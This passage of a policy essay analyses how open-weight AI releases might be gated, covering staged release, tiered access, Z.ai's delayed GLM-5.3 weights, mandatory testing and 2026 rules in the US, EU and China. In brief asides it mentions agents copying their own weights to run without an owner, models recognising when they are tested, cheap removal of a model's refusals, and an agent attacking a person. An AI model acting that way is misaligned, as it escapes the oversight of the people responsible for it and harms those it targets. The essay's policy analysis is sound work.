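Rivalry protects honest users from a gatekeeper's bad decisions but helps attackers, as the chikungunya and Z.ai cases suggest. Adding stages hinders attackers but exposes honest users to more bad decisions. In this example, combining the two stops 98% of attackers while shutting out hardly any honest users, and no gatekeeper's decision is final. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, the AI stage disappears and the share of attackers who get through rises from 2% to about 7%, so the remaining stages still stop about 93%.

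Real gates are less independent than this. The same trick may fool all three AI companies, and suppliers may copy one another's blacklists. Many crimes also have fewer stages. Someone who hacks a hospital with a downloaded model may face only one gate, the hospital's own security.

Rival companies are also not independent of a government that can send all of them the same letter. Open models from other countries are some protection against this, though Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China may not want its most dangerous models to be open either. Legal limits on the government would help more directly. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The Ninth Circuit found that the encryption rules lacked a firm deadline and court review. A law with both would still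 have let Commerce act quickly against Fable, but Anthropic could have challenged the evidence before a judge while its customers waited.

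## Staged release, testing and other partial gates

A developer has options between keeping a model's weights private forever and publishing them on the first day. It can widen access in steps, let outsiders test the model before the last step, or rely on controls run by others to catch misuse after release. How much these measures help depends on what would make an open release safe.

Tse and colleagues think whether a model is safe to publish depends on society as much as on the model. They consider where people will run it, who might misuse it and what it would let those people do, then weigh these risks against how much harm society can withstand. So the same model might be reckless to publish this year but fine to publish in two years, if people have patched their software and tightened checks on DNA orders by then.

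They also argue that an ability should count as dangerous sooner in an open model than in a closed one. An open release reaches all attackers at once, including teams that can strip its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can turn some attackers away. So an open release is safe if defenders can cope with the worst version that a well-funded team could make from the weights.

The framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. That seems too quick, because an agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights, which makes it easier for the agent to keep running without an owner.

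### Opening a model in stages

OpenAI used staged release as early as GPT-2, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ordinary ways to reduce risk. Thinking Machines published a more detailed version on 31 July 2026. The company explains what each stage is for but not what evidence should end it, so the last column below is only a suggestion.

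| Stage | Purpose | Evidence that might justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders can use the model | Find and fix weaknesses | Most of the fixes have reached users' machines |
| Vetted defenders can retrain it on the developer's servers | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The tools work against a version with no safeguards |
| Vetted researchers can study its internals | Learn how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become | Several teams have tried to bring out its worst abilities and broadly agree on the result |
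| The public can use it under monitoring | See how people misuse it | Defenders could cope with the misuse if the monitoring stopped |
| Anyone can download the weights | Let people run and alter it freely | None, because nobody can reverse this stage |

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is an example of the first stage. As an example of the second, Thinking Machines cites a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The winning team had retrained a model to find and repair software flaws.

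The company admits that it has not worked out what evidence should justify each step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework. Until somebody answers these questions, a developer in a hurry can declare any stage finished.

Monitoring during the public stage will also tend to underestimate what criminals would do with a private copy, because those who know that a company is watching will behave better or stay away.

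Time also limits staged release. Open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so if a developer spreads its stages over a year, a rival will probably have published a similar model by then. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly, but hospitals and small companies can't always patch their systems as fast as AI develops.

Thinking Machines has a financial interest in part of this plan, since it sells Tinker, a service that lets customers retrain models without receiving the weights. It says such services provide most of the benefits of openness. They let people adapt a model cheaply, but customers still have to trust the host with private data, and the host can withdraw the model.

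### Sorting models into tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes sorting models by risk. Most could stay fully open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but was useful to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, and others could experiment with it in a sandbox without holding its weights. Some models might never be safe enough to open at all, which would leave most of the world without them.

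The main difference from Thinking Machines' plan is that Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. They contrast Anthropic, which treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous, with DeepSeek, which published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the dangers that worried Anthropic, but the two companies were not applying a common standard.

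Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Özcan and colleagues base their approach on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which share sensitive records with approved researchers. But a single leak of a model's weights is as bad as full publication. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. If 200 laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the host.

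### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai has tried a short version of staged release. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 through its own service but held back the weights until 28 August. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tried the model first, followed by ordinary customers. (Z.ai's staff helped write that account.)

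The delay was too short to protect much software. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that its systems had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public at the launch, and Z.ai was still notifying projects about the rest. In the earlier example of a head start, defenders needed a month to write a fix, so a two-week delay would have protected nobody. Even if every fix had been ready on the first day, about 60% of the machines in that example would still have been exposed when the weights came out.

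Z.ai also spent the two weeks on what ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* calls evaluation and hardening. The hardening can't have done much to stop a determined attacker, since Anthropic later removed most of the model's refusals for a few thousand dollars. The evaluation could have been more useful, but Z.ai had announced the approximate release date before it had the results. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that the company let the announced date pass, which is some sign that it took the work seriously.

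The two-week delay was also too short for the American government's testers at CAISI, who published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became publicly available. If Z.ai had given CAISI the model at launch and held back the weights for five weeks, it could have seen a similar assessment before releasing them.

Z.ai's other precaution was in the licence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition for companies that sell access to the model. ilSoftware.it reports that those with revenue above a set level may need to pass a security review by Z.ai. This is a sensible place for a gate, because few people can run a model with 753 billion weights at home and many will use it through a large host. But criminals with their own servers can ignore the licence, and smaller hosts are exempt.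 The condition also gives Z.ai some power over the companies most able to undercut its own service, so safety may not have been Z.ai's only motive.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came with an ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking.

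### What a mandatory test would involve

If governments required the safety tests that Amodei wants, they would have to decide who runs them. Developers know their own models best, but they lose money if a model fails a test, and private testers need the developers' business. A public institute such as CAISI or Britain's AISI has less reason to be lenient, and security agencies can brief it on secret threats. But the June order against Fable shows how a government might misuse such power, so the institute would need clear legal limits.

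Testing would have to cover what people could turn a model's weights into. Tse and colleagues want testers to have full access to a model so that they can retrain it, edit it and merge it with others. Asking a model ordinary questions gives only a lower bound on what it can do, and frontier models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve a model's hacking ability. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released about two months earlier, and every improvement came from further training. The score Z.ai reported on the hacking test ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and similar skill and computing power could have attempted the same kind of training. Testing GLM-5.2 as published would not have revealed this gain, and a rule that covered only new base models would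 not have applied to GLM-5.3.

The hardest decision is which test results should block a release. For hacking, a regulator could refuse any model that builds working attacks on up-to-date browsers until the browser makers have fixed the flaws it uses. For biology, the regulator could compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, and refuse a model that raises their success by more than an agreed amount.

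Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator relied on trials like the one by Hong and colleagues. If it approved every model not shown to be dangerous, a model that doubled novices' odds of finishing would pass almost two times in three. If it blocked every model not shown to be harmless, it would block nearly all of them, because ruling out even a modest effect takes thousands of participants. A workable rule would probably use quick written tests to clear weak models and save the expensive trials for the few that beat experts on those tests.

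A national rule reaches only the developers, hosts and users whom the country can punish. If America blocked a model, a Chinese company could still publish an equally capable one, and Americans could download it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open weights would give other countries the lead in open models.

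Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes rewarding American AI companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The reward would be an exemption from antitrust law, which the companies want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. These models could give businesses a safer alternative to Chinese ones, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from using a Chinese model.

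### The rules in late 2026

No US federal law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no released Chinese model had exceeded that threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25.

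The US government has been more concerned with who makes the models. In August, officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models, but Rogin and Frankel found no agreement on what to do (*Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). A congressional report in November recommended building up American alternatives. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea but finds the report vague about the security risks (*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). On OpenRouter, 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes anyone who runs a model privately.

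The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Act should therefore cover the largest Chinese models. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if the weights are open. A company that alters someone else's model enough can become responsible for it. But developers do the testing themselves and don't need permission to release a model. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a dangerous model, but a recall works only if the model is closed.

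China may end up with the strictest gate of the three. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, recounts reports that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a bar on publishing them. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of these tests:

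- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least two trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as ability or use

Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* adds that the draft would completely ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. The Commerce Ministry gave the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure as one reason for the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. In ChinaTalk's view, several of the rules have more to do with protecting Chinese companies' technology.

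The effect on open models is hard to predict. Weights that are already public fall outside the draft, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules are final. Open-source exports could also qualify for "automatic" licences, and Colville asks whether these will amount to more than paperwork. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from China's long support for open models, although President Xi praised open-source AI as recently as July.

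If China enforced the draft strictly, it would slow the spread of open weights more than any American law could, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. But size and ranking are poor measures of danger. GLM-5.3 has well under half the two trillion weights at which a model would need a licence. And export controls don't stop the Chinese government from using the most dangerous models itself.

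### Bans and chokepoints

An American ban on Chinese open models would be hard even to define. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes awkward cases that a ban might have to cover, such as an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, an American start-up that has improved one, and an altered version hosted in Europe. Officials would have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one.

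Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Drawing on the histories of encryption and nuclear material, Khawam suggests that these are advanced chips and, to some extent, unpublished weights. Once the weights are public, the best remaining places to intervene are the services and supplies an attacker needs.

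### Gates that need no central owner

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether a gate controls an ability or only who can use it easily. Most of the gates below do the latter, which can still be worthwhile, as spam filters show.

| Gate | Harm it can reduce | How someone with a private model escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting sites | Casual use of models altered for abuse | Keep an old copy, or swap files directly |
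| Cloud providers | Fraud and hacking that need many processors | Buy the hardware, or rent it under a false name |
| DNA suppliers | Viruses made from mail-order DNA | Find a careless supplier, or use a synthesis machine |
| Identification of agents | Fake accounts, harassment, and agents nobody can trace | Have the agent pose as a person |
| Faster patching | Break-ins through known flaws | Find a new flaw, or attack a neglected machine |

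Sites such as Hugging Face can remove models that people have altered to produce images of child abuse or to help with crime. They have to act quickly, because the full GLM-5.3 was downloaded over 94,000 times within five days. Tse and colleagues also warn that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone alters it and uploads the new version. These sites can also protect honest users. Özcan and colleagues describe a scanning tool, Guardian, that has found security problems in thousands of models on Hugging Face.

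Cloud providers are most useful as a gate for the largest models. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops with up to 128 GB of memory, which can run models of about 120 billion weights. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, so most people who want to use it will need somebody else's servers. A cloud company could verify the identity of customers who rent many processors and investigate complaints about them. It shouldn't routinely read what they ask the model, since privacy is one of the main reasons honest businesses choose open weights. This gate will become less effective as smaller models improve.

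Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks by DNA suppliers among the measures that make society more resilient. Requiring these checks by law would help with careless suppliers if enough countries did it. Makers of small synthesis machines could build the same checks into their products, although a skilled owner might disable them.

Identification could work like certificates for websites. An agent would present a signed credential linking it to a registered owner, and each website would decide whether to admit agents without one. Scott Shambaugh could then have reported the agent that attacked him to someone able to find its owner. Several competing organisations could issue the credentials, so that no single one decided who may run an agent. The scheme would not stop an agent that breaks in through a software flaw, and websites that required all other visitors to prove they were human would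 burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Z.ai's long list of undisclosed flaws suggests that the main limit on patching is labour. Someone has to check each report, write the fix and persuade people to install it. Models can help with the first two tasks. Governments could pay to get fixes installed at hospitals and town councils, which would also protect these institutions from attackers who use closed models or no model at all.

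Some harms bypass all five gates. A man who uses a private model to make sexual images of a neighbour doesn't have to order anything, break into anything or rent a server, and nobody can intervene until he shares the images. Hidden labels in AI-made pictures don't solve this, because someone who holds the model's weights can usually remove the labels. The best chance to prevent this kind of harm is before release, when the developer can still leave the relevant material out of the training data.
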